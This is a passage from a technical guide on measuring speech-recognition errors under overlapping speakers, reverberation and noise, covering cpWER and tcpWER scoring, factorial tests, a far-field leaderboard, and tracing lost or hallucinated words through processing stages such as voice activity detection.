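The clean speech around a short overlap can also make the overlap's effect on WER look small. With both speakers at equal levels and an overlap ratio of 0.2, the average WER was 10.5%, against 4.8% without a second voice. But Jung and colleagues note that the overlap covered only about 15% of each speaker's utterance. If all the extra errors fell in that part, WER there rose by about 38 percentage points, compared with 5.7 over the whole utterance.

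Similar voices make it harder to tell who said what. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recorded conversations, measured how alike two speakers sounded by using a separate model to turn each voice into a vector and then comparing the vectors. The more alike the speakers sounded, the more often a system gave one speaker's words to the other. The correlation was modest, between 0.25 and 0.32 for the seven systems tested, but it appeared even when only one person was talking. Testing a system only on pairs of one man and one woman will probably give too favourable a result.

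Listeners also say "mm-hm" or "right" while someone else is talking. These short replies, called backchannels, often fall entirely within the other person's sentence, so their overlap ratio is 100% even if they last only a third of a second. They are hard for diarization, the step that works out who speaks when. Jung and colleagues tested two diarization programs on public recordings. The better one assigned 7.2% of speaking time wrongly overall, but 16.9% in segments of up to one second.

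If Ana asks "shall I cancel the order?" and Ben says "no" before she has finished, omitting his reply from the transcript changes the outcome. Yet it adds only one deletion to the score, the same as a missing "mm-hm", which rarely matters. A tester should therefore count short replies separately, particularly "yes" and "no".

### Scoring several speakers

If a recogniser produces only one transcript from a mixture of two speakers, the tester can score it against each speaker's reference transcript separately. The lower error rate shows which speaker the recogniser followed.

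Systems for meetings usually produce one stream of text per speaker, with labels such as "speaker A" instead of names. Before counting errors, the scoring program has to decide which label belongs to which person. The concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) joins all of each person's utterances into one text, does the same for each label, and tries every way of pairing people with labels:

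cpWER = lowest total number of errors for any pairing ÷ number of reference words

Two speakers allow two pairings, and four speakers allow 24. If the system produces too few labels, the program adds empty streams.

For example, Ana says "please turn the heat down" and, a few seconds later, "it is too warm". Ben talks over the end of her first sentence with "no leave it on". The system gets all 13 words right but attributes Ana's second sentence to Ben. Stream A contains "please turn the heat down", and stream B contains "no leave it on it is too warm".

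| Pairing | Errors for Ana | Errors for Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is Ana, B is Ben | 4 deletions | 4 insertions | 8 |
| A is Ben, B is Ana | 4 substitutions, 1 deletion | 4 substitutions, 1 insertion | 10 |

The program chooses the pairing with 8 errors, so the cpWER is 8 ÷ 13, or 61.5%, even though every word was transcribed correctly. Each word assigned to the wrong speaker counts as two errors, a deletion for the person who said it and an insertion for the other speaker.

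A system that labelled both of Ana's sentences correctly but left out Ben altogether would have only four deletions and a cpWER of 30.8%. This would halve the error rate, even though the transcript would no longer contain Ben's objection. Which transcript is better depends on the use. In meeting minutes, attributing a statement to the wrong person may well be worse than omitting it, but people reading live captions need the words more than the names.

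### Adding a time limit

cpWER ignores when each word was spoken, which causes problems in long recordings. If a system misses a "yes" in the third minute and invents one in the fortieth, the scoring program may match the two and count no error. The time-constrained version, tcpWER, allows a match only if the two words lie within a set time of each other, usually five seconds. Otherwise the program counts a deletion and an insertion.

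If a system gave Ana and Ben the right words and labels but placed "it is too warm" 20 seconds late, the cpWER would be 0%, but the tcpWER would be 61.5% because those four words would again count twice.

The limit has to leave room for error because reference texts often give times only for whole utterances, so the program must estimate when each word occurred. *MeetEval* (2023), which introduced tcpWER, provides free software for computing both scores. Because a tighter limit can raise the tcpWER, two systems' scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same limit.

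The two scores can differ widely. *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on office meetings from the NOTSOFAR-1 collection. Microsoft's VibeVoice, a language model trained to transcribe conversations, had a cpWER of 35.8% and a tcpWER of 36.6%. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash had a cpWER of 39.1%, only slightly worse than VibeVoice's, but a tcpWER of 126.3%. Gemini's timestamps were too inaccurate for a product that lets users click on a sentence to hear it, but the timing errors would matter less for a written summary.

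### Separating wrong names from wrong words

A high cpWER can come from wrong words or wrong speaker labels, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of wrong labels with a diarization-invariant cpWER, which is calculated after giving each segment of the transcript the label that produces the fewest errors. Subtracting this corrected score from the ordinary cpWER shows roughly how much wrong labels add. In the example with Ana and Ben, the corrected score is 0%, so wrong labels account for all 61.5 points.

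The researchers warn against ranking systems by the corrected score. A system could lower it by splitting its transcript into very short segments, because the scoring program could then assign almost every word whichever label gives the lowest score.

For systems that output several streams of text without identifying speakers, von Neumann and colleagues recommend another score, ORC-WER. It assigns each reference utterance to the output stream where it causes the fewest errors, so speaker labels mostly don't affect the score.

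Transcripts can attribute words to the wrong speaker even when people rarely talk over one another. *SPGISpeech 2.0* (2025) presents recordings of company earnings calls, with the worst overlaps largely removed. A small version of NVIDIA's Canary, trained on these recordings, had a WER of 5.33% but a cpWER of 18.08%, because many words were attributed to the wrong speaker, an error that WER does not count. Adding a diarization model lowered the cpWER to 13.39%.

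### Overlap in real meetings

To measure the effect of overlap in a real meeting, the tester needs the start and end times of each person's speech, which are easier to mark with a recording from each person's own microphone. The tester can then cut out the overlapped stretches and score them alone, or transcribe the whole meeting and count errors separately for overlapped and single-speaker speech. The two methods can give different results because cutting removes surrounding speech that the recogniser might have used as context.

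The amount of overlap varies widely. Two people speak at once in 21.0% of the test portion of AMI, a public collection of recorded meetings, and in 13.6% of ICSI, a similar collection, according to *Scaling Multi-Talker ASR with Speaker-Agnostic Activity Streams* (2025). In French news and debate broadcasts, the share was about 5.9%.

Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, extracted the overlapping speech from 18 AMI meetings and ran their company's commercial recogniser on it. The WER was 53.35%. The recogniser deleted close to 40% of the words, almost all of them from one speaker in each overlap. It recovered only about 18% of the words from the speaker it picked up second. The 40% and 18% figures are consistent, because missing 82% of one speaker's words and none of the other's would lose 41% overall if both said the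 same number of words.

Combining the transcript with that of a second recogniser, word by word, lowered the WER to 37.87%. The 95% interval for the improvement is 11.0 to 19.5 points, but it is probably too narrow because the researchers resampled single clips instead of whole meetings. The second recogniser's training data also included AMI, which may have inflated the gain. All the speech was in English, and Petrocheilos and colleagues do not extend the result to Greek.

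They decided not to use the combination in their product, partly because overlap makes up only about 3.2% of the meeting audio in their own data. A small share like this can almost hide a severe failure:

contribution to the WER = share of the words × WER in overlap

If 3.2% of a meeting's words are in overlapping speech and 53% of those are wrong, overlap adds 0.032 × 53, or 1.7 points, to the meeting's word error rate. In a meeting of 1,000 words, that is 17 errors, which could include most of what one person said while interrupting. With AMI's overlap share of 21%, the same error rate would add 11 points.

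Two people talking at once produce about twice as many words per second as one person, so overlap that takes up 3.2% of the speaking time could hold around 6% of the words and add more than 3 points to the error rate.

Petrocheilos and colleagues estimate that even with perfect detection of overlap, the combination would improve the score for whole meetings by less than 1% in relative terms. They seem to have multiplied the 29% relative improvement by 3.2%, which would be right only if overlapped speech had the same error rate as the rest. Their measured error rates give a saving of 15.5 × 0.032, or 0.5 points. That is about 5% of the recogniser's 10.58% WER on English business meetings, which is still a small gain but several times larger than their estimate.

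### Overlap's share of the errors

Tawara and colleagues report a much larger contribution. In their NOTSOFAR-1 results, the 32% of segments that contain overlap account for about 90% of the errors. If those segments also held 32% of the words, a word in them would be about 19 times as likely to be wrong as a word elsewhere.

But the overlapped segments are longer. They contain 176,608 of the 235,740 reference words in the same study, or 75%. People talk over each other only about 29% of the time in these meetings, so the overlapped segments probably include many words that one person spoke alone, before or after the interruption. For a fairer comparison, the table divides the errors in each kind of segment by the number of words in it. It covers VibeVoice and a system from the Japanese company NTT that uses several microphones and separates the voices before recognition.

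| Recordings | System | tcpWER with overlap | tcpWER without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office meetings, 3 to 7 people | VibeVoice | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Office meetings, 3 to 7 people | NTT | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| Dinner parties, 4 people | VibeVoice | 78.4% | 51.5% |
| Dinner parties, 4 people | NTT | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| Interviews, 2 people | VibeVoice | 20.1% | 12.0% |
| Interviews, 2 people | NTT | 14.2% | 16.6% |

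In the office meetings, words in overlapped segments were about three times as likely to be wrong. Those segments also include speech without overlap, so the error rate during the overlap itself is probably higher. At the dinner parties, VibeVoice got about half of the words wrong even without overlap. Those recordings were made in a larger, more reverberant room with music playing, so overlap explains only part of the difficulty. In the interviews, NTT's system did slightly worse without overlap, and Tawara and colleagues suspect this is because it miscounted the speakers.

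VibeVoice made an especially large number of deletions during overlap. Its transcripts often included only the dominant speaker and left out short replies. In meetings with more than four people, DiCoW, a system based on Whisper that first works out who speaks when, tended to detect speakers who did not exist and give them text, which counted as insertions.

Tawara and colleagues also propose a version of tcpWER that uses a language model to measure how close each transcribed utterance is in meaning to the reference. In one example, the transcript adds "yeah yeah yeah" to the end of a sentence, which raises the ordinary WER to 50% but the new score to only 5%. Changing "it is lovely" to "it is not" gives an ordinary WER of 33% and a new score of 67%. The new score doesn't solve the problem of short replies, because an entirely missing utterance still counts by its number of words, so Ben's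 missing "no" would be one error, the same as a missing "mm-hm".

### Missing speech or the wrong speaker

MS-Bench, which is separate from MSI-Bench, contains 32.7 hours of conversation with 2 to 14 speakers. He et al. used it to compare utterances with no overlap to utterances in which someone else was talking at least half the time. Both kinds came from the same recordings, so the room and microphones were the same.

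In all seven systems, heavy overlap raised the rate of word errors by 27.2 to 38.6 percentage points and the share of utterances attributed to the wrong speaker by 4.2 to 19.1 points. Some of the increase may come from the kind of speech, since heavily overlapped utterances are often interruptions or short replies, which are harder to recognise anyway. He et al. also found that speaker attribution errors became more common within half a second of a change of speaker, even without overlap, while word errors did not clearly increase.

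The systems marked 71% to 93% of the overlapped speech as belonging to at least one speaker, but only 31% to 63% as belonging to the correct one. He and colleagues conclude that the systems often detect the speech but assign much of it to the wrong person.

The increase in wrongly assigned utterances supports that explanation, but a system that drops the second speaker could produce similar figures. If it follows Ana through every overlap and ignores Ben, it marks all of the overlapped time as speech but assigns only half of the speech, Ana's, to the correct speaker. That 50% is well within the reported range. Counting Ben's missing words separately from his words that appear under Ana's name would distinguish the two failures.

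## Combining the conditions and testing in real rooms

In a meeting, the microphone picks up overlapping voices, reverberation and the noise of a fan or projector at the same time. Adding up the increases in WER measured for each effect separately can greatly underestimate the total increase, because a recognizer may get a word right under each condition alone but wrong under all three together.

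Suppose a consonant is 15 dB quieter than the vowel before it. When the consonant arrives, the vowel's reverberant tail has fallen to 18 dB below the vowel, and a fan is as loud as the tail in the same frequency band. The consonant is 3 dB louder than either, just enough to count as audible under the rule used for the glimpse proportion. But two unrelated sounds of equal level combine to be 3 dB louder than either alone, so the tail and fan together are as loud as the consonant, and it no longer counts as audible. Testing with only the tail or only the fan would miss this problem.

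Heavier damage can have the opposite result. If the tail alone hides the consonant, the recogniser may get the word wrong before the tester adds the fan, and the fan then causes no additional error. *Long-Term Conversation Analysis* (2024) tested noise and reverberation separately on speech altered to protect privacy, and reports this kind of ceiling effect. Where the alteration had already caused a high WER, noise or reverberation had little room to raise it further.

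### A factorial test

A factorial test measures joint effects by transcribing the same utterances under every combination of conditions. If reverberation, noise and a second voice can each be present or absent, every utterance has eight versions.

Testers have to set the noise level carefully when they compare dry and reverberant speech. Saini and colleagues count reflections as speech when they compute the SNR. In a room with a direct-to-reverberant ratio of −6 dB, only a fifth of the speech energy is direct sound. At an SNR of 5 dB, that direct sound is 2 dB weaker than the noise, whereas in dry speech it is 5 dB stronger. Setting both versions to 5 dB would therefore raise the noise relative to the direct sound in the reverberant version, and the result would look like a joint effect of reverberation and noise.

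One way to avoid this is to prepare each part of the mixture once and switch it on or off:

1. Convolve the target speech with the full impulse response for the reverberant versions, and with only its direct part for the others. The direct sound then has the same level in all eight.
2. Scale one noise excerpt against the direct sound with the usual mixing formula, and use that same excerpt in every noisy version.
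3. Prepare the second voice in the same way as the target, with its own impulse response.
4. Add the parts together. If any mixture is too loud for the file, turn all eight down by the same amount.
5. Transcribe all eight versions and score them against the target speaker's words.

The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented).

| Added to the clean speech | WER | Increase in points | Sum of the separate increases |
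|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | | |
| Reverberation | 7% | 3 | |
| Noise | 6% | 2 | |
| Second voice | 14% | 10 | |
| Reverberation and noise | 16% | 12 | 5 |
| Reverberation and second voice | 24% | 20 | 13 |
| Noise and second voice | 19% | 15 | 12 |
| All three | 41% | 37 | 15 |

Adding the separate increases to the clean score predicts a WER of 19% with all three conditions, but the measured WER is 41%. For two conditions, the joint effect is

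joint effect = WER(both) − WER(first only) − WER(second only) + WER(neither)

For reverberation and noise, this gives 16 − 7 − 6 + 4, or 7 points. The three pairs have joint effects of 7, 7 and 3 points, which explain 17 of the 22 points missing from the prediction. The other 5 appear only when all three conditions are present.

The full table also helps developers decide what to fix. Removing reverberation from the full mixture would lower the WER from 41% to 19%, but a developer who had tested reverberation alone might ignore it, because by itself it adds only 3 points.

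An increase larger than the sum can occur without any special interaction between the conditions, if each one multiplies the WER. In the example, reverberation multiplies the clean WER by 1.75, noise by 1.5 and the second voice by 3.5. Together, these factors would give a WER of 36.8%, not far below the 41% in the table. A report should give all eight WERs so that readers can check the combined result against both adding the increases and multiplying the factors. To get a confidence interval for a joint effect, the tester can calculate the effect for each random draw of speakers in the bootstrap. The interval will usually be wider than for a single increase, because the joint effect combines four error rates.

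### Evidence that the effects do not simply add

There is little measured evidence on how noise and reverberation combine. Kim (2025), in *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, calls their combined effect "often super-additive", meaning larger than the sum of their separate effects, but gives no measurement or citation with that statement.

*Multichannel Online Dereverberation based on Spectral Magnitude Inverse Filtering* (2018) gives indirect evidence that reverberation does more harm when it comes with noise. It tested two methods for removing reverberation on simulated far-field speech with different amounts of noise. The researchers drew this conclusion because both methods lowered the WER more at low SNRs than at high ones. This assumes that the methods removed only reverberation. If they also suppressed some of the noise, part of the larger gain came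 from that.

Goswami's study of simulated rooms was nearly a factorial test, but it did not test white noise on dry speech. Without that condition, we can't tell how much of the 23-point increase from adding noise to reverberant speech was due to noise and reverberation acting together. Saini and colleagues also did not test noise on dry speech.

A rough comparison across studies suggests that noise and reverberation together raise WER far more than either does alone. Kong and colleagues found that noise at 0 dB added only 1.5 to 2.9 points to the WERs of six recognisers on LibriSpeech, and Goswami found that reverberation without noise added 2.5 points. In simulated rooms with noise at −2 to 6 dB, Saini and colleagues found an average WER 37 points above that for clean speech. However, most of their speakers were not native speakers of English, and the sentences, rooms, noises and recognisers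 differed between studies. Their direct sound was also weaker than it should have been at the stated SNRs. None of these measurements includes a second speaker.

### The Far-Field ASR Leaderboard

Saini and colleagues' test is the basis of the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard (FFASR), a public ranking that Treble Technologies (2026) launched with Hugging Face in June 2026. Treble sells acoustic simulation and offers ready-made far-field datasets for training and testing recognisers. Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Treble, and the eighth works at Hugging Face.

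To make the test, the researchers recorded 15 people each reading 80 English sentences in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs almost all reflections. One annotator listened to the 1,200 recordings and discarded 311 with mispronunciations, hesitations or technical faults. The researchers convolved the remaining 889 with impulse responses from 14 simulated furnished rooms, including living rooms, classrooms and restaurants. They added one or two noise sources and a little microphone hiss.

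The table shows the nine conditions and the WERs of the top 15 of the 24 systems on the leaderboard when Saini and colleagues wrote the paper.

| Condition | Average WER | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Near-field, without room or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% to 5.4% |
| Office, measured impulse responses | 29.0% | 20.0% to 45.0% |
| Office, simulated impulse responses | 27.7% | 18.6% to 42.6% |
| Still talker, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% to 15.1% |
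| Still talker, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% to 29.5% |
| Still talker, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% to 57.0% |
| Moving talker, 14 dB or more | 11.5% | 8.2% to 16.8% |
| Moving talker, 8 to 12 dB | 23.2% | 15.3% to 32.3% |
| Moving talker, −2 to 6 dB | 43.5% | 30.7% to 60.0% |

The step from near-field speech to a still talker at 14 dB or more adds both a room and noise, so the 5.7-point increase can't be divided between them. Saini and colleagues write that each condition varies a single acoustic factor, but this is true of the steps between noise levels, not of this one. The paper also doesn't give the noise level for the two office conditions, so their high WERs are not a measure of reverberation alone.

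Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* describes the audio as "speech recorded across a room", although the researchers simulated the room acoustics by computer in all eight far-field conditions. Visitors can compare models across the conditions and see how their ranking changes from the easiest to the hardest.

The ranking of the 15 systems changes between near-field speech and the loudest noise. The best and worst differ by only 1.6 points near-field but by 28.6 in the loudest noise. Compressed versions of Whisper and the smallest Canary models score about as well as the others near-field but worst in the loudest noise. The paper gives scores for only two named models, because the ranking will change as developers submit new ones. With a still talker at −2 to 6 dB, Whisper base had a WER of 117% and Whisper tiny 137%, although both score below 10% on clean speech. Their transcripts included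 repeated phrases and invented sentences, often where the audio contained only noise.

The main ranking uses the average of the near-field score and the three scores for a still talker. The largest near-field gap between two of the 15 systems changes that average by 0.4 points, whereas the largest gap in the loudest noise changes it by about 7. The ranking therefore mostly reflects performance in loud noise. For someone choosing a recogniser for a quiet office, the scores for 14 dB or more are a better guide than the ranking.

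Saini and colleagues also measured how noise changes the effect of a talker's movement on WER. Movement added an average of 1.3 points to the WER in the quietest noise, 2.7 in the middle range and 2.2 in the loudest. They had expected this increase to keep growing with the noise, and suggest that loud noise already causes most of the errors that movement would otherwise cause. The 95% intervals for the middle and loudest ranges overlap (2.2 to 3.2 points and 1.7 to 2.7), so the drop between them may not be real. The rise from the quietest to the middle range is clearer, though the still and moving recordings are matched only by SNR range, not clip by clip.

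Developers submit a model that is publicly available on Hugging Face, and the leaderboard runs it on test recordings that the developers never receive. Keeping the recordings private makes it hard to train a model on them, but also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. The leaderboard omits commercial recognisers that run only on their owners' servers, because testing them would require sending the private audio to another company. The launch announcement also mentions competing speech, but the conditions in the paper have one talker each, and Saini and colleagues list multi-speaker input as future work.

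### Simulated rooms, measured rooms and live recordings

The researchers used the office conditions to compare Treble's simulation with measurements. They used 44 impulse responses from one real office in three states: with bare brick walls (RT60 of about 0.9 seconds), with furniture (about 0.6 seconds) and with sound-absorbing panels (about 0.3 seconds). They then simulated the same positions and tested the recognisers on both sets.

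The measured and simulated WERs differed by 1.7 points on average. Saini and colleagues see no systematic bias in the simulation, but their figures suggest a small one, since WERs were on average 1.3 points higher for the measured versions (95% interval 0.7 to 1.9). For the 15 leading systems, the two WERs differed by at most 2.8 points, which could swap systems ranked next to each other but would hardly change the overall order in a field that spans 24 points. For less robust systems, the gap reached 12.7 points. The results come from a single office, as the researchers acknowledge, and a company that sells the simulator helped to produce them, so an independent comparison in other rooms would be valuable.

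*Treble10* argues that far-field tests are reliable only if the simulated acoustics are accurate enough. Simple simulators treat sound as rays that bounce off surfaces, so they leave out how it bends around furniture. Treble's simulator treats sound as waves up to 2 kHz and as rays above that. The more accurate wave calculation therefore mainly improves the lower frequencies, but most of the energy in consonants lies between 2 and 8 kHz.

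Measured impulse responses include the effects of real walls and furniture at every frequency, but only for the positions where someone placed the loudspeaker and microphone. Testing with a talker who walks across the room requires responses along the whole path, which are much easier to simulate than to measure.

Both methods usually start from speech recorded in a quiet place, but people in noise raise their voices involuntarily, which is called the Lombard effect. Their pitch rises, their vowels get longer, and more of the energy moves to middle and high frequencies. Human listeners understand this speech better than quiet speech with the same noise added. A recogniser might benefit in the same way, or it might do worse if its training data contained little raised speech. A simulated test could therefore be too harsh or too lenient. The effect is weaker when people read lists aloud than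 when they need someone to understand them, so a tester who records people in noise should have them talk to each other, for example to plan a route, instead of reading a script.

The device is another source of error. Conference systems often combine several microphones to favour sound from one direction, cancel the echo of their own loudspeakers and adjust the volume automatically. Pind, Treble's chief executive, notes in *Beyond the Lab* (2026) that benchmarks rarely represent such processing. The leaderboard has the same limitation. It uses a single audio channel and imitates the device only by filtering very low frequencies and adding some hiss. Convolution with a fixed impulse response can't reproduce processing that changes with the sound.

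Playing clean speech through a loudspeaker in the real room and recording it with the real device captures the effects of both the room and the device's processing, and the original words still serve as the reference. This method doesn't capture how people raise their voices or turn their heads as they talk.

| Test audio | What the tester controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated impulse responses | Words, room, distance, movement, noise level | Acoustic details outside the simulation, raised voices, most device processing |
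| Measured impulse responses | Words and noise level in a real room | Positions without a measurement, raised voices, most device processing |
| Speech from a loudspeaker in the room | Words, positions, noise | Raised voices and natural movement |
| Live recordings | The room, the device and the speakers' task | A clean copy of the same speech, exact noise levels |

Live recordings can still provide a paired comparison if every speaker also wears a headset microphone. According to Pind, George Saon of IBM compared headset and distant recordings of the same speech from the AMI meetings and found WERs about 2.5 to 4 times as high on the distant microphones. Headset recordings aren't perfectly clean, because they also pick up other people in the room.

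### From dinner parties to meetings

The CHiME challenges, a series of public competitions, made live recordings a standard test of speech recognition. CHiME-5 in 2018 and CHiME-6 in 2020 used recordings of dinner parties, where guests moved around, interrupted each other and talked over the sounds of cooking and eating. CHiME-6 also had teams work on recordings not already divided into utterances, so their systems had to determine who spoke when.

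CHiME-7 kept the dinner-party recordings and added two other collections to test whether one system could work in different settings. It ranked the nine teams by a score that also penalised words attributed to the wrong person. All nine used end-to-end recognisers, which map sound to text with one network, whereas most teams in CHiME-6 had combined separately trained parts.

Saini and colleagues call collections like these excellent for testing a complete system but poor for isolating one cause of errors, since distance, overlap and hesitant speech all occur together. A factorial test is less suited to testing a complete system but can isolate causes, so a tester who finds a high WER in live recordings can use one to look for the cause.

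*Single- and Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement and Separation for Far-Field Conversation Recognition* (Masuyama, 2025), a lecture at the JSALT summer workshop on speech technology, reports a WER above 35% for meeting transcription, compared with under 3% on clean data. It lists noise, reverberation and overlap among the causes, and reports that overlap takes up more than 15% of meeting time.

Some newer figures look much better. Cohere (2026) reports a WER of 8.15% for its Transcribe model on AMI meetings and 1.25% on the easier part of LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings. In the same table, Zoom Scribe scores 10.03% and 1.63%, and IBM's Granite 8.44% and 1.42%. The table doesn't give the microphone distance, but the scores come from the Open ASR Leaderboard, whose English test sets Saini and colleagues describe as mostly close-microphone speech. If the AMI scores are for headset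 recordings, the factor of 2.5 to 4 that Saon found would put Cohere's model at very roughly 20% to 33% on distant microphones. Much of the difficulty would then come from how people talk in meetings, since all three models make about six times as many errors on AMI as on audiobooks even without the distance.

Tawara and colleagues' 2026 results on NOTSOFAR-1 office meetings are a better guide to distant recordings. VibeVoice had a tcpWER of 36.6%, close to the figure in Masuyama's lecture, and NTT's multi-microphone system had about 15%, calculated from its error rates with and without overlap. Both scores include speaker and timing errors, so they cannot be compared directly with WER on clean speech.

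## Finding which stage lost or invented the words

A high WER on meeting recordings doesn't reveal which part of the system failed. In many products, the sound passes through several stages before any text appears:

1. The device processes the microphone signal, for example to cancel echo.
2. A program removes noise or separates voices.
3. Voice activity detection screens out apparent silence.
4. The system cuts the remaining audio into segments.
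5. The recogniser decodes each segment into text.

Developers may not know about every stage the audio passes through. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) points out that operating systems often suppress noise or cancel echo by default. The step that cuts audio into blocks is also easy to overlook. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) describes a live system that gives Whisper blocks of at most 1.3 seconds. If someone is still talking when a block reaches this limit, the system deletes any word the cut may have truncated and moves that word's audio to the next block. A fault in this step could lose a word or write it twice, however good the recogniser is.

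### Saving the audio after each stage

A tester can look for the faulty stage by saving the audio after each stage and transcribing every saved version with the same recogniser and settings. If a word disappears or an extra word appears after a stage, the tester can then examine that stage.

In a hypothetical example, someone in a kitchen quietly says "don't order the fish" and then, louder, "order the soup". The product transcribes this as "Order the soup. Thank you."

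| Saved audio | Transcript from the fixed recogniser |
|---|---|
| Unprocessed microphone signal | don't order the fish order the soup |
| After the device's processing | don't order the fish order the soup |
| After noise removal | don't order the fish order the soup |
| After voice activity detection | order the soup |
| After cutting, one segment at a time | order the soup / thank you |

The speech detector discarded the quiet sentence but kept a stretch of refrigerator hum at the end. The recogniser produced no words for the hum while it was attached to speech, but transcribed it as "thank you" once the cutting stage had made it a separate segment. Someone who saw only the final text would probably have blamed the recogniser for both errors.

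An error that appears at one stage may also have a cause in another. Noise removal may have weakened the quiet sentence enough for the detector to miss it, even though the recogniser could still have transcribed it. The tester can check this by running the chain again without noise removal. If the sentence comes back, the two stages caused the loss together. The "thank you" also has two causes: a segment without speech reached the decoder, and the decoder produced words for it. Fixing either would remove the error.

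A tester can suspect a cause from one recording, but needs a full test set to measure how much it matters, counting deletions and insertions after every stage against the same reference texts. The fixed recogniser should normally be the one in the product, since recognisers react differently to processed audio. It should run without its own speech detector, which could hide the loss the tester is looking for. If a word is already wrong in the transcript of the unprocessed signal, the later stages did not cause that error.

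Hosted services don't let a tester save the audio between stages, so the tester has to change settings and compare results. Mansoor and colleagues did this to find where Zoom and AssemblyAI lost whispered words. Zoom normally ended a segment after 600 milliseconds of silence. Raising this to five seconds lowered the share of missing words from 27.6% to 21.2%. Turning off end-of-turn detection in AssemblyAI's newer model lowered its share only from 25.7% to 22.7%. Most of the missing words were therefore lost elsewhere in these services, in either the recogniser or another speech detector.

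Words can also be missing because the service didn't respond in time. On recordings with babble, Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of 100 clips, and the researchers scored these as empty transcripts. Its WER on the other 33 clips was 40.3%.

### When a speech detector discards speech

Mansoor and colleagues also ran Whisper large-v3 with two speech detectors, Silero and TEN. A detector can just mark where to cut the audio, or it can also remove everything it classifies as silence. The table compares these setups on the researchers' own recordings and on whispered speech from the EARS collection.

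| Audio that Whisper receives | WER, quiet room | WER, whispered | WER, whispered (EARS) | Clips without speech that produced text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, cut at pauses that Silero finds | 8.3% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 6 of 10 |
| Only what Silero classes as speech | 8.0% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 0 of 10 |
| Only what TEN classes as speech | 7.2% | 10.7% | 14.4% | 2 of 10 |

Silero stopped Whisper from writing text over silence, but it also discarded much of the whispered speech. A test with ordinary speech in a quiet room would have missed this loss, because the WER hardly changed there. The researchers' own whispered set is small, but EARS confirms the loss, with an increase of 26.8 points (95% interval 21.3 to 32.2). TEN's increase of 2.9 points on EARS could be due to chance.

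Whispering doesn't vibrate the vocal folds, which probably makes whispered speech harder to tell from noise. Silero classed 37% of the short windows of whispered speech as speech, while TEN classed 79% as speech. Lowering Silero's threshold to 0.2 helped only a little, and the WER on whispered speech was still 41.1%. But TEN more often classes background talk as speech, which could let a second person's words into the transcript.

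Losing whispered speech is worse than leaving in the text that was suppressed in this test, which was only a stray full stop or the word "so". But Whisper-1, a version that OpenAI hosts, produced text for all ten clips without speech, mostly "you" or "Thank you for watching." OpenAI's streaming version of Whisper produced no text for those clips and still had a WER of only 8.9% on the whispered ones. A system can therefore avoid both inventing text and losing whispered speech, though outsiders can't see how this one does it.

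In another deployment of Whisper, switching off the Silero speech detector lowered the WER on whispered speech from 80.7% to 61.1%. The server still had its own speech detection, which may explain much of the remaining error. After fixing one faulty stage, a tester therefore needs to repeat the diagnosis.

Whispering is a severe test, and these results don't show how often the detectors discard normal speech from across a room. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software, but they released their recordings, code and transcripts, so others can repeat the comparison.

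### Why a decoder writes over silence

Whisper estimates whether a recording contains speech, but according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the estimate comes from the same decoder that writes the text, not from a separately trained speech detector. OpenAI's software can discard the text if the estimated probability of "no speech" is high enough. Zolkepli warns that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, doesn't offer this setting.

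During silence, the decoder has little to rely on except its expectations about which words are likely, and it should stop before writing any. Zolkepli argues that models rarely learn this because most of the audio in speech collections contains someone talking. He searched two collections for clips on which Whisper large-v3 either wrote words where Silero found no speech or repeated a token at least six times. He found this in 0.41% of clips in GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos trimmed to the parts with speech, and in 54.70% of clips in AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube audio.

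He also tested Whisper on audio that should produce an empty transcript. Large-v3 output words for 61.9% of the room-tone clips, 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the clips of other non-speech sounds. Counting a lone full stop as output raises all three rates to 100%. The room-tone figure comes from only 42 clips, and some of the music may contain singing, so the result for other sounds is the most reliable.

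Zolkepli collected 4,421 real recordings that had already made a model fail and in which Silero detected no speech. Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 99.9% of them. This figure is a useful baseline for testing remedies, but it doesn't show how often Whisper fails on ordinary recordings. Silero may also have missed some faint voices.

In a related failure, the decoder repeats the same word or phrase many times. A few such clips can account for much of a test's WER. One version of Whisper trained further on Malay speech had a WER of 60.7% on real Malaysian recordings, but 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips that contained long repetitions.

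### Words after the end of the recording

In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), Wright, Liberman and colleagues tested recognisers on nearly ten hours of poetry readings and discussions. Whisper sometimes kept producing text after the audio had ended, as if continuing a story, so the researchers counted these extra tokens separately. The table shows three versions of Whisper with standard settings, and the turbo version with two extra options.

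| Whisper version | WER | Insertions | Tokens after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v2 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 76 |
| Large-v3 | 15.4% | 5.6% | 124 |
| Turbo | 11.2% | 2.9% | 1,601 |
| Turbo with both options | 9.5% | 1.3% | 0 |

The options make Whisper record the time of each word and skip long silences where its text looks like a hallucination. They lowered turbo's insertion rate by 1.6 points and its WER by 1.7, so nearly all the improvement came from removing extra words. Wright and colleagues note that Whisper's output varies somewhat between runs, but random variation is unlikely to explain a fall from 1,601 tokens to none.

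Checking only the end of a transcript would miss many of the inserted words. Large-v3 had almost twice turbo's insertion rate but less than a tenth as many tokens after the end of the recording, so most of its extra words were within the recording. A tester can look for those words by comparing the times of the transcribed words with the times when someone was speaking.

### Making the recogniser quieter

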